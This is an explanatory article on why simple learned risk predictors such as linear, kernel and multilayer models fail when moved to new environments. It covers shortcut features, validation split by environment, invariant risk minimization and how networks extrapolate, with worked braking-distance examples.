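# Why simple learned risk predictors fail in new environments, and what non-linear models change

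## What a learned risk predictor is and how its transfer is tested

A learned risk predictor is a small statistical model that takes a description of a situation or action and scores how likely harm is. Engineers fit it to past cases with known outcomes. Robots use these models to avoid collisions, hospitals use them to estimate which patients are in danger, and software developers use them to flag runs of AI agents (language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) that seem likely to fail. Many are very simple: a person chooses a few input quantities, and the model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results.

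Such predictors can look nearly perfect on data from the environments they were trained on and do worse than guessing in others. An environment is a source of data with its own regularities, such as a building, a game level, a dataset or a hospital. It is harder to determine whether replacing the weighted sum with a more flexible model prevents this drop than to explain why the drop happens, because no single published experiment appears to compare linear, kernel and multilayer models on the same hand-built danger features across environments. The evidence consists of partial comparisons from several fields.

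### A robot that scores its own actions

Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, built a planner for a radio-controlled car that drove at up to about 8 m/s through buildings it had no map of. At each step the planner chose from a library of short manoeuvres, using the probability that each one would leave the car where no braking or steering could prevent a crash. The model estimated this probability from four hand-built features, meaning quantities that a person chose and defined: the smallest distance to a known obstacle along the manoeuvre, the average open range in a 60-degree cone ahead, the length of the straight free path, and the speed at the end. Distance alone would not be enough because, as *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) points out, a fast robot can keep its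 clearance just above the permitted minimum and still have no room to brake.

The simplest model for this job is a linear head:

p = σ(w·φ + b)

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values for one action, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The product w·φ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. The bias b shifts this total by the same amount for every action. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the shifted total, called the logit, into a number p between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 giving 0.5. Training searches for the w and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

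Suppose a linear predictor has two features, speed in metres per second and distance in metres to an obstacle straight ahead, with invented weights of 1.5 and −2 and a bias of −2. At 4 m/s with the obstacle 3 m away, the logit is 6 − 6 − 2 = −2 and p is about 0.12. At 6 m/s and the same distance, the logit is 9 − 6 − 2 = 1 and p is about 0.73. Much larger models can also end in a linear head. *DevGRU* (2026), a robot navigation system, uses a neural network to condense a depth image into a list of numbers and a linear head to turn that list into a collision probability.

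The outcomes, or labels, come from several sources. Richter and colleagues generated theirs in simulation. They put the car at a random position in a training map, picked a manoeuvre, and searched for a collision-free continuation over the next three manoeuvres (6 m). They labelled the case 1 if none existed. For AI agents, the label is usually whether the run failed. In medicine, it is often a human judgement. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) lists differences in labelling practice among the reasons diagnostic models generalise poorly between hospitals.

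How a risk score should be tested depends on how people use it. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used one predictor as a "blocker". If an agent's preferred action scored above a threshold, the blocker rejected it and checked the next-best action, and if no action passed, the episode ended. They also studied a score that would prompt a call to a human. Richter's planner multiplied the risk by a penalty and added the result to the travel time, so the car slowed down whenever the time saved was not worth the danger. Because it has no threshold, this planner needs accurate probabilities, whereas a blocker only needs scores that fall on the correct side of its threshold.

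### Two ways for a new environment to differ

The invented weights above fail at higher speeds. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs v²/8 metres to stop, which is 0.5 m at 2 m/s, 2 m at 4 m/s and 8 m at 8 m/s. The linear head's p = 0.5 boundary is a straight line that meets this curve at 2 and 4 m/s and stays close to it in between, so nobody would notice the difference in a cramped office. At 8 m/s, though, the boundary is at 5 m, while the car needs 8 m to stop. The head therefore gives an obstacle 6 m ahead a p of only 0.12, even though the car can't stop before hitting it.

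This is covariate shift. The distribution of the features, P(φ), changes in the new environment, but the risk given those features, P(harm | φ), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this the natural assumption when the inputs cause the outcome, as speed and distance do here. The model in the example fails partly because of its limited capacity, meaning the range of functions it can fit, since a straight line cannot follow a parabola.

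If the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well, a car moving at 4 m/s needs 4 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 3 m away that it would have avoided on a dry floor. The same speed and distance now carry a different risk, which makes this concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of dataset shift, because no learner can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between features and labels. The remedy it gives is to train again, possibly on new labelled examples. More model capacity does not help, because a model whose only inputs are speed and distance must predict the same risk on both floors.

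Another solution is to measure the floor's grip. With grip as a third feature, the wet building becomes a case of covariate shift again. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a company preprint on robot arms, includes friction among the inputs to a logistic failure model. Richter and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the features, the probability of collision does not depend on the map. If two environments have the same feature values but different risks, they conclude that the features "are simply not rich enough". This is a reasonable rule for a designer, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find the missing feature before it causes a collision.

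Kernel methods are one of two families of models with more capacity than the linear head. A kernel method stores its training cases and scores a new case by its similarity to them. Richter's version is essentially a weighted average of past outcomes, with the largest weights on the nearest cases, plus a built-in default. It can fit non-linear patterns in the data, but far from all stored cases the average has almost no relevant data to draw on.

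A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes the features through one or more hidden layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. With enough hidden units, an MLP can fit complex relationships between the features and risk, including ones that hold only in the range its training data covers.

### Ranking, thresholds and probabilities

The most common measure of a risk predictor is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that harmless cases tend to score higher than harmful ones. In *Successful but Unsafe* (2026), a benchmark of collisions by navigation agents, warning signals taken from the agents' own outputs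 had AUCs from 0.301 to 0.673. The signal with the lowest AUC is still informative, because flipping its sign would give 0.699, but nobody could tell that it needs flipping in a new environment without labels.

Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of cases that fall on the correct side of one cut-off. It is easy to interpret, but when harm is rare, a useless predictor that never raises an alarm scores well. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about one in ten actions scored 10% should end in harm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats calibration as most important when a model is applied to a new population, where the developer's own data can no longer show that the model is reliable.

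These measures come apart easily. Each row below describes 100 invented actions and a threshold of 0.5.

| Scores and outcomes | AUC | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 harmful actions score 0.4; 50 harmless ones score 0.2 | 1.00 | 50%, no harm blocked | Fails |
| Every action scores 0.1; 10 are harmful | 0.50 | 90%, no harm blocked | Holds |
| 50 score 0.99, of which 45 are harmful; 50 score 0.01, of which 5 are harmful | 0.90 | 90% | Fails (overconfident) |
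| 60 score 0.45, of which 27 are harmful; 40 score 0.05, of which 2 are harmful | 0.73 | 71%, no harm blocked | Holds |

The predictor in the first row ranks cases perfectly, but a blocker built on it would let every crash through, so good ranking in a new environment is not enough to show that a blocker will work there. A fall in AUC can also be misleading. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) notes that discrimination, the ability to separate harmful from harmless cases, depends on how the features are distributed within each group. A building with many borderline cases can therefore lower the AUC even if the relation between features and harm hasn't changed.

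### Overfitting to a sample and overfitting to an environment

Overfitting normally means that a model has learned chance patterns in its sample. If three of the twenty recorded crashes happened at 3.1 m/s, a flexible model may predict a higher risk at that speed than at nearby speeds. Training it on a few hundred more cases from the same building will correct the error.

Collecting more data from the training environments does not remove overfitting to them, because the pattern is real there. Suppose that in offices a short free path ahead usually means the car is approaching a wall. In each office, 50 of 100 recorded actions end in harm, and the path was short in 45 of the harmful actions and 5 of the harmless ones. In a warehouse, close-set racks keep the car slow and safe, and the crashes happen in long aisles where forklifts cross. There the path was short in only 10 of 50 harmful actions,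 but in 40 of 50 harmless ones. Path length is then a shortcut feature, which means it goes with harm in the training environments but has no relation, or the opposite relation, to harm elsewhere. A stable feature keeps the same relation to harm in all the environments considered. A predictor that learned in the offices to treat short paths as dangerous has an AUC of 0.90 in every office and 0.20 in the warehouse. Recording more office actions would make the 0.90 estimate more precise but would not improve the warehouse result.

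An ordinary test can miss this failure. If we pool 1,000 actions from nine offices and the warehouse and set aside a random fifth for testing, all ten buildings are likely to appear in both the training and test sets. The expected AUC is 0.83, which looks like the score of a decent predictor with some noise.

The better test splits the data by environment. A held-out environment is one that contributed no data to training or tuning. Kenton and colleagues split their game levels this way, assigning whole environments to either training or testing. Leave-one-environment-out testing trains a predictor on nine buildings, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each building has been held out once. In the invented case, the nine offices give 0.90 each and the warehouse gives 0.20. The mean is 0.83 again, so reporting only the mean hides the failure in the warehouse. Without any warehouse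 data, every fold would have given 0.90.

Pooling can also mislead by making a predictor look accurate when it has no information about the individual case. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an AI agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUC of 0.900 over the twenty runs but exactly 0.500 within each task. Nearly all of the pooled AUC comes from comparing runs of different tasks. The effect is large in practice. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found that 99.66% of the pairs of failed and successful runs in its data compared different programming issues. A score based only on each issue's difficulty reached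 0.92 on the pooled data, compared with 0.62 to 0.63 for predictors based on what the agent had done.

Data must be split by whatever will be new when the predictor is used. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Repeating the wrong split many times makes the estimate more stable but does not reduce its bias.

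Leinonen and colleagues tested how accurately performance on a new data source can be estimated, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They trained on four sources, estimated performance from those four, and compared the estimate with the result on the fifth. For logistic regression, a linear model using 22 features, random splits of the pooled data overstated the AUC by an average of 0.180 when all diagnoses were pooled, and by 0.047 when the AUC was calculated for each diagnosis and then averaged. Leaving out one source at a time reduced these average errors to 0.008 and below 0.001. However, the errors that averaged 0.008 had a standard deviation of 0.144 across the five sources, so a single leave-one-source-out estimate could still be far off in either direction.

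The same study also tested XGBoost, a non-linear model made of many decision trees, on the same 22 features. Random splits were untrustworthy for this model too, overstating its performance by 0.088 on the lumped measure and 0.068 on the averaged one. The overstatement was larger than the linear model's on one measure and smaller on the other.

Even when data are split by environment, the test can mislead if the test environment is used to tune the model's settings. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) notes that most of the gains from special training methods on Colored MNIST disappeared when settings were chosen without the test environment. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label in training, and the correlation is reversed in the test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) sets out a procedure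 that avoids using the test environment for tuning. Each training environment is held out in turn, the settings with the best average performance on the held-out environments are chosen, and the model is retrained on all the training environments before it is tested.

How the data is split can change whether a simple or a flexible model looks better. *Refnd* (2026), a study of data leakage, compared a linear model with an MLP at predicting how strongly small proteins act against microbes. Under a random split, the MLP had a large lead. Under a strict split that kept related proteins together in either the training or the test set, both models fell to a correlation of roughly 0.51 with the measured values, and the linear model did slightly better.

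## Theory: why a linear model leans on features of its training environments

If a shortcut feature predicts harm better than a stable one in the training data, the best-fitting weights rely mainly on the shortcut. An example with two features can be solved exactly and shows how large the resulting error can be.

### A two-feature example

Let y be +1 if an action ends in harm and −1 if it does not, with both outcomes equally likely. The stable feature, x₁, equals y plus noise of variance 1 in every environment. The shortcut feature, x₂, equals y plus noise of variance 1/4 in the training environment, which makes it the clearer signal there. In the new environment, x₂ equals −y plus noise of the same variance. All the noise is Gaussian, and the noise in x₁ is independent of the noise in x₂.

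Bayes' rule gives the best weights. Take a feature whose mean is m for harmful actions and −m for harmless ones, with noise variance v. The evidence for harm in a value x is the log of the ratio between the two Gaussian densities:

log [p(x | harm) / p(x | no harm)] = [(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2v = (2m/v)·x

The best weight is therefore 2m/v, which is 2 for x₁ and 8 for x₂. The bias is 0 because the outcomes are equally likely, and the two terms add because the noise is independent. The logit is therefore 2x₁ + 8x₂. A linear head can represent this logit exactly, so a model with more capacity could not fit the training environment better.

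For harmful actions in training, the logit has a mean of 2 + 8 = 10 and a variance of 2² × 1 + 8² × 1/4 = 20. A Gaussian variable with that mean and variance is positive 98.7% of the time. In the new environment, the mean falls to 2 − 8 = −6 and the variance stays at 20, so the logit has the right sign only 9.0% of the time. By symmetry, the percentages are the same for harmless actions.

| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in new environment | AUC in training | AUC in new environment |
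|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, with weights 2 and 8 | 98.7% | 9.0% | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| Shortcut only | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Stable only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model also makes these errors with high confidence. A typical harmful action in the new environment has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which gives a logit of −6 and a predicted risk of about 0.25%.

The optimisation worked correctly here. Adding the shortcut raised training accuracy from 84.1% to 98.7%, so a method that minimises only training error should keep it. Keeping it would even be sensible if nearly all new environments resembled the training one, because the two-feature predictor has the higher average accuracy unless more than about one new environment in six reverses the shortcut. But that average would not show that the predictor is wrong 91% of the time in buildings where the shortcut is reversed.

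### Three causes and how to tell them apart

Shortcut features, missing variables and too few training environments can each make a predictor fail in a new environment, even when a straight line fits the hazard well. Each calls for a different remedy, so it helps to know which one is causing the failure.

If a shortcut feature causes the failure, removing it makes the relationship between the remaining features and risk the same across environments. In the example, the same values of x₁ and x₂ imply a different risk in the new environment, so there is concept shift when both features are used. The risk given x₁ alone is the same everywhere. An engineer with labelled cases from both environments can see this by fitting a model to each. The weight on x₁ stays at 2, while the weight on x₂ goes from 8 to −8.

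If a relevant variable is missing, no selection from the existing features will have the same relationship to risk in every environment. Speed and distance both matter on the wet floor described earlier, and dropping either one doesn't make up for the missing measurement of grip. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) give the example of hospitals that apply different criteria when diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays, so two patients with the same lungs can have different labels. They point out that when the environment affects the label directly like this, there is in general no way to process the image that makes the label independent of the hospital.

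A lack of environments is harder to notice, because the training data may contain no sign of a problem. If x₂ follows the same pattern in every training building, separate fits to each building will all give weights of about 2 and 8. When this is the cause, performance in held-out environments stays flat as engineers add cases from the same buildings but improves as they add new buildings. It usually occurs together with a shortcut, which causes the errors in new environments but is hard to detect because the training buildings vary too little.

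Varied training environments are of limited use if their data are pooled. Suppose nine buildings follow the training pattern, a tenth reverses the shortcut, and each supplies the same large number of cases. A linear model fitted to the pooled data by least squares is right 97.3% of the time in the nine buildings but 40% of the time in the tenth, even though the tenth was in its training data. Fitting a separate model to each building and comparing them would have revealed the shortcut.

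### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built this comparison between environments into the training objective in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They object to the common practice of shuffling data from different sources together, because shuffling destroys the information about which patterns are stable.

Their first example has a numerical outcome. A cause x₁ has variance v, the outcome y equals x₁ plus noise of variance v, and a consequence x₂ equals y plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have v = 10 and v = 20. Least squares on both features gives x₁ and x₂ weights of about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. When x₁ is the only feature, its best weight is exactly 1 in both environments. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization, pools the environments and puts a large weight on x₂, so the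 resulting predictor fails wherever something disturbs x₂.

Two common remedies don't help in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst error among the training environments is equivalent to ordinary training on a reweighted mixture of them, and a model trained on any such mixture still favours x₂. Other methods select features whose distribution is the same in all environments, which would rule out x₁ because its variance doubles from one environment to the other.

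Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, divides the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ converts the original features into new ones, or simply drops some of them, and a final model w turns the result into a prediction. With Rᵉ as the average loss in environment e, the objective is:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also be the best final model for Φ in every training environment separately

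Suppose the two-feature example has a second training building, where x₂ has a noise variance of 1. The best weights are 2 and 8 in the first building and 2 and 2 in the second. If Φ keeps both features, no single w is best in both buildings, so the constraint is not met. If Φ keeps only x₁, a weight of 2 is best in both, and the constraint is met. A Φ that discards both features also meets the constraint, but it predicts badly, so its loss is too high to minimize the objective.

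This problem is hard to solve because it nests one optimisation inside another, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an approximation called IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·(dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ is the whole predictor and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The derivative measures how much an environment's loss would change if we scaled all the predictions slightly up or down. It is zero in every environment when rescaling would not reduce the loss in any of them, and λ sets how heavily nonzero derivatives are penalized.

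*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) notes that with only one training environment, the constraint has no effect and IRM becomes ordinary training. IRM also needs a relationship that is stable across environments. *Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (2026) describes the favourable linear case, in which the same features have the same coefficients in every environment, and differences between environments reveal both the features and their coefficients.

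A related theorem in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows how to recover the causal linear predictor by looking for equal errors across environments. The theorem requires the causal predictor's error to be the same in every environment. Arjovsky's example doesn't meet this requirement, because the causal predictor's error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM avoids the requirement by comparing the best weights across environments instead of the errors.

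### How many environments the linear theory requires

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the IRM objective succeeds in a model that generalises the two-feature example. The outcome is either +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The stable features are Gaussian with means proportional to the outcome, and their parameters are the same in every environment. The environmental features are also Gaussian, but their means and variances can change between environments. The predictor receives a mixture of the stable and environmental features from which the originals can be recovered. The linear theorem requires both the mixture and Φ to be linear. The analysis also assumes unlimited data from each environment and a record of which environment each case came from.

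The result depends on whether the number of training environments, E, exceeds d, the number of separate features whose relation to the outcome can change between environments (the environmental features). If E is at most d and the environments' means are linearly independent, some linear predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM will select it instead. If the outcomes are not too unbalanced, there is even a predictor that uses only environmental features and beats the invariant one in every environment where those features separate the outcomes more clearly than the stable features do.

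The proof uses a combination of environmental features whose best weight happens to be the same in all the training environments. For example, suppose two shortcut features, x₂ and x₃, both have noise variance 1/4. Their means for harmful actions are 1 and 0.5 in one office, and 0.5 and 1 in another. For harmless actions, the signs are reversed. Each feature's best weight differs between the offices, but their sum has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1/2 in both, so its best weight is 6 in both. The sum satisfies the IRM constraint and is right 98.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the stable feature. If both shortcuts reverse in a new building, the sum is right 1.7% of the time. Adding a third office in which both means are 1 would show that the sum is unstable, because its best weight there is 8.

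If E is greater than d, every linear predictor that satisfies the constraint and uses any features uses only the stable ones, and the best of these predictors solves the IRM objective. This holds under two conditions that rule out coincidences. No environment's mean can be a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights, and a ratio calculated from the noise variances must differ between at least two environments. When E is d + 1, however, the ratios are always equal, so the proof as written needs at least d + 2 environments.

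In a simulation with three stable and six environmental dimensions, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM's performance changed at the number of training environments predicted by the theorem. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. With up to six training environments, IRM generally did about as well as ordinary training and failed just as badly when the environmental correlations reversed. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor, but the optimisation was unstable and often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless the researchers tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

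Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier guarantee for linear models requires more environments. For inputs with n dimensions and a representation of rank r (the number of independent quantities it keeps), there must be more than n − r + n/r suitably varied environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that nothing in the IRM objective controls r, so the guarantee does not establish what the method will find.

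These counts matter less for hand-built features than for images. A predictor with four features, at least one of them stable, has at most three environmental dimensions, so five suitably different buildings would satisfy the linear theorem if its other assumptions held. A linear head on a network that outputs hundreds of numbers could need hundreds of environments. The buildings must also differ in how their shortcuts relate to harm, so twenty offices with the same relationship count as one environment.

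### Later replies and tests

The theorem concerns exact solutions of the IRM objective, whereas most experiments use IRMv1. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that the two can give different answers even on a problem with two binary features. In their first example, where IRM works, the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time, and the shortcut matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Ordinary training produces a model that predicts from the shortcut, so it is wrong 90% of the time in a test environment where the shortcut matches only 10% of the time. IRM and the simplified version behind IRMv1 both use the stable feature instead.

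They then made the stable feature match 90% of the time and the shortcut 80% and 75%. In the reversed environment, full IRM had a squared loss of 0.18, ordinary training 0.28, and the simplified version 0.38. The problem remains even with infinitely many training environments. All three predictors gave the same yes-or-no answers, so they differed only in confidence. That difference would matter to Richter's planner but not to a blocker with a threshold of 0.5.

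Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is very sensitive to sampling. Even when a relationship is identical in two buildings, it will look slightly different in a finite set of records from each, so a method that requires exact invariance can reject the right predictor.

Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, found little difference between IRMv1 and ordinary training. Both were right 57% of the time on a coloured-digit task. On PACS, a set of pictures in styles such as photographs and sketches, IRMv1 reached 73% and ordinary training 74%. Xu and Jaakkola's own method reached 78% on the digits and 81% on PACS. It learns a representation on which a final model fitted in one training environment has low error even in whichever other environment it does worst. This is close to using a leave-one-environment-out test as the training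 objective.

Slavutsky and Blei propose adding a separate constant for each environment to a shared prediction when the environment changes the label directly. In a linear head, this would mean a different bias b for each building. The model estimates how much these constants vary and averages over their possible values when predicting for a new building. This method allows for a missing factor without identifying it, and it suits environments that differ by an overall shift in risk better than those that reverse the effect of a feature.

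Slavutsky and Blei compared the methods on four tasks of predicting the activity of molecules from unfamiliar structural families. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training on three of them, once by only 0.004, and the results varied widely between runs. Their own model was the most accurate on all four. However, on two tasks its accuracy was identical to three decimal places in every run, which would also happen if the model always predicted the more common class. The AUC would show whether it did, but they don't report it for these tasks.

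David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, has since accepted much of this criticism. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), he writes that the evidence for IRM's advantage over ordinary training "was limited". He gives two reasons: a single label per case carries too little information to identify a stable mechanism, and the optimisation is so hard that researchers had to rely on approximations. For a linear risk predictor with a few named features, the idea behind IRM is more useful than the algorithm. An engineer can apply it by fitting the predictor separately in each environment and checking which weights change.

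### What weight penalties and feature selection can do

Weight penalties are the standard protection against overfitting. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss, which discourages large weights. In the two-feature example with squared-error loss and no penalty, the shortcut's weight is four times the stable feature's. As the penalty grows, the ratio falls towards one to one, and accuracy in the new environment rises from 9% towards 50%. It never exceeds 50%, because the shortcut's weight is always larger.

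Shrinking all the weights equally helps even less. Halving both weights makes the model less overconfident, raising the predicted risk of the typical harmful action in the new environment from 0.25% to 4.7%, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC stays at 0.03.

Selecting features by how well they predict in training makes the failure worse. Someone who can keep only one feature will choose the shortcut, which is 97.7% accurate in training but 2.3% accurate in the new environment. A lasso penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the loss and can set some of them to zero, also favors the shortcut. If both features are first rescaled to have equal variance, as is usual, the stable feature's weight is the first to reach zero as the penalty increases.

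Feature selection works against shortcuts when the criterion is stability across environments. Four hand-built features have only 16 subsets, so an engineer can test whether each subset implies the same risk in all the training environments. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) concludes that if no environment changes how the direct causes produce the outcome, the subsets that should pass are those that contain all the direct causes and none of the outcome's effects. This result also requires each effect's link to the outcome to change in at least one environment, because otherwise a subset containing that effect may pass. Each direct cause must also shift in at least one environment, or a subset that lacks it may pass.

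Feature selection can remove a cause of harm that the training environments never shift. If every training floor is dry, grip never varies and has no predictive value, so both ordinary selection and a stability test will accept a predictor without it. The predictor then lacks a measurement it needs in the first wet building, and neither a penalty nor a selection rule can supply a variable that nobody recorded. When a feature has a known physical link to harm, an engineer therefore has a good reason to keep measuring it even if the data show no benefit. A linear head still cannot learn the right weight for grip from floors that are all alike, but the measurement lets the engineer detect that a new floor is different.

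Stability tests are also unreliable with limited data. Two natural designs that Patel tried rejected truly stable subsets 49.3% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The design he finally chose did better but still rejected them too often.

If there are too few training environments, a penalty can reduce the influence of chance patterns in each building's sample, but it adds no information about buildings outside the data. Setting its strength by leave-one-environment-out testing helps only when the shortcut works differently across the training environments. If x₂ works equally well in all of them, the test will favour weights close to 2 and 8. A few hundred labelled cases from one building where x₂ behaves differently would help more than any further tuning, provided the engineer fits a model to that building separately before pooling its data with the rest.

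## Theory: what kernels and multilayer networks can and cannot repair

In the two-feature example, a linear head could represent the best training predictor exactly, and it still failed in the new environment. With stopping distance, the error comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship that is the same in every environment. The braking car described earlier needs v²/8 metres to stop from v m/s. Suppose an engineer has records only for speeds up to 4 m/s and needs a prediction for 8 m/s. The last column of the table gives the speed at which the car would hit a wall if it started braking at the predicted distance from it.

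| Model | Predicted stopping distance at 8 m/s | Speed on impact |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero | about 0 m | 8.0 m/s |
| Normalised kernel average | about 2 m | 6.9 m/s |
| Straight line through the records at 2 and 4 m/s | 5 m | 4.9 m/s |
| ReLU network that keeps its slope at 4 m/s | about 6 m | 4.0 m/s |
| Linear model with v² as its feature | 8 m | 0 m/s |

The kernel methods and the network can fit the curve below 4 m/s more closely than a line can, but both kernel methods do worse than the line at 8 m/s. Extra capacity improves the fit where there are data, but predictions outside that range depend on the model's mathematical form.

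### Kernel methods away from their data

A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two cases are. The common Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), equals 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Many kernel methods predict with a weighted sum over the training cases:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Each training case xᵢ contributes a bump centred on itself, and training sets the heights αᵢ so that the sum of the bumps roughly matches the recorded outcomes.

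With records at only 2 and 4 m/s and a length scale of 1 m/s, the heights are about 0.23 and 1.97. The sum gives 1.34 m at 3 m/s, where the car needs 1.13 m. At 6 m/s it gives 0.27 m instead of 4.5 m, and at 8 m/s it gives less than a millimetre because both bumps are close to zero there. A length scale of 4 m/s raises the prediction at 8 m/s to 2.4 m, and one of 20 m/s raises it to 4.9 m, almost the same as the straight line. All three versions fit both records exactly, so training error can't be used to choose between them.

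A Gaussian process uses the same kind of sum but starts from a prior mean, the value it predicts without data, and also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Far from the records, the prediction returns to the prior mean and the uncertainty rises to its starting level. A prior mean of zero is dangerous here because the model would then predict that a fast car stops instantly. If the engineer sets it to 10 m, the model predicts about 10 m at 8 m/s, which is wrong but safe. Richter's collision model has a default for the same reason.

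A normalised kernel average divides by the total similarity:

f(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)yᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The shares add up to 1, so the prediction can never leave the range of the recorded outcomes yᵢ. If the longest recorded stop is 2 m, the model never predicts more than 2 m at any speed. At 8 m/s with a length scale of 1 m/s, the record at 4 m/s gets about 22,000 times the weight of the record at 2 m/s, even though neither is relevant. Dividing by the total similarity also hides the lack of data, because the shares add up to 1 however small the total is. An engineer can keep the total as a separate output and use it as a warning, since it falls from about 1.1 at 4 m/s to 0.0003 at 8 m/s.

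### What a hidden layer adds

A linear head adds up separate effects, so the value of one feature can't change the effect of another. Suppose a robot meets a person in a corridor, and they collide if both keep to the same side. Let r be 1 if the robot is on the left of the corridor and 0 if it is on the right, and define q the same way for the person. No linear head can classify all four combinations correctly from r and q, because any weights that give both same-side cases a positive logit also give one to at least one of the harmless cases.

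Two hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs) solve this problem. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Let h₁ = max(0, r − q) and h₂ = max(0, q − r), and let the logit be 3 − 6h₁ − 6h₂. If the robot and the person are on the same side, both units output 0 and the predicted risk is 95%. If they are on different sides, one unit outputs 1 and the predicted risk is 5%. The effect of the robot's position depends on the person's position, which statisticians call an interaction. A kernel method can also fit this interaction, and so can a linear head if the engineer adds a feature for "same side".

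The repair works in a new building only if the training data contain enough of the four combinations. If everyone in the training buildings keeps right, the robot's position alone predicts every collision, and a network can fit the data without learning an interaction. A network that learned only "right is dangerous" would be wrong every time in a building where people keep left.

### How networks continue beyond the training range

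Each ReLU unit adds one bend to the network's output as a single input varies, and the output is straight between bends. Nothing in training favours useful bends where there are no data, so the output continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. The slope of v²/8 at 4 m/s is 1 metre per m/s. A network that has learned this slope predicts 2 + 4 × 1 = 6 m at 8 m/s.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, ran almost the same test. They trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, then evaluated them between −6 and 6. A ReLU network should continue roughly along 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6. The correct value is 36, so the prediction is three-quarters of what it should be, the same ratio as 6 m to 8 m. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network using GELU, a smoothed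 version of ReLU that is common in language models, followed the parabola most closely between −6 and 6, but its error also grows without limit beyond that range. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

More data in the training range improves the fit there but doesn't correct the curve's shape outside it. When Rocha and colleagues kept the network's size fixed and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the improvement came from placing them better. Adding layers doesn't help outside the range either, since the extra bends go where the data are. Even inside the range, improving accuracy takes many more straight pieces as the number of features grows. Rocha and colleagues estimate that reducing the error to a tenth takes about 3 times as many pieces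 with one feature and 100 times as many with four.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this straight-line behaviour follows from how networks train. Their theorem covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Along any direction away from the origin, the network's predictions approach a straight line, and the difference between their slope and the line's shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. The proof relies on the infinitely wide network making the same predictions as a kernel method that uses the neural tangent kernel. Unlike the Gaussian kernel, this kernel does not fade with distance, so the predictions continue along a line instead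 of returning to a default.

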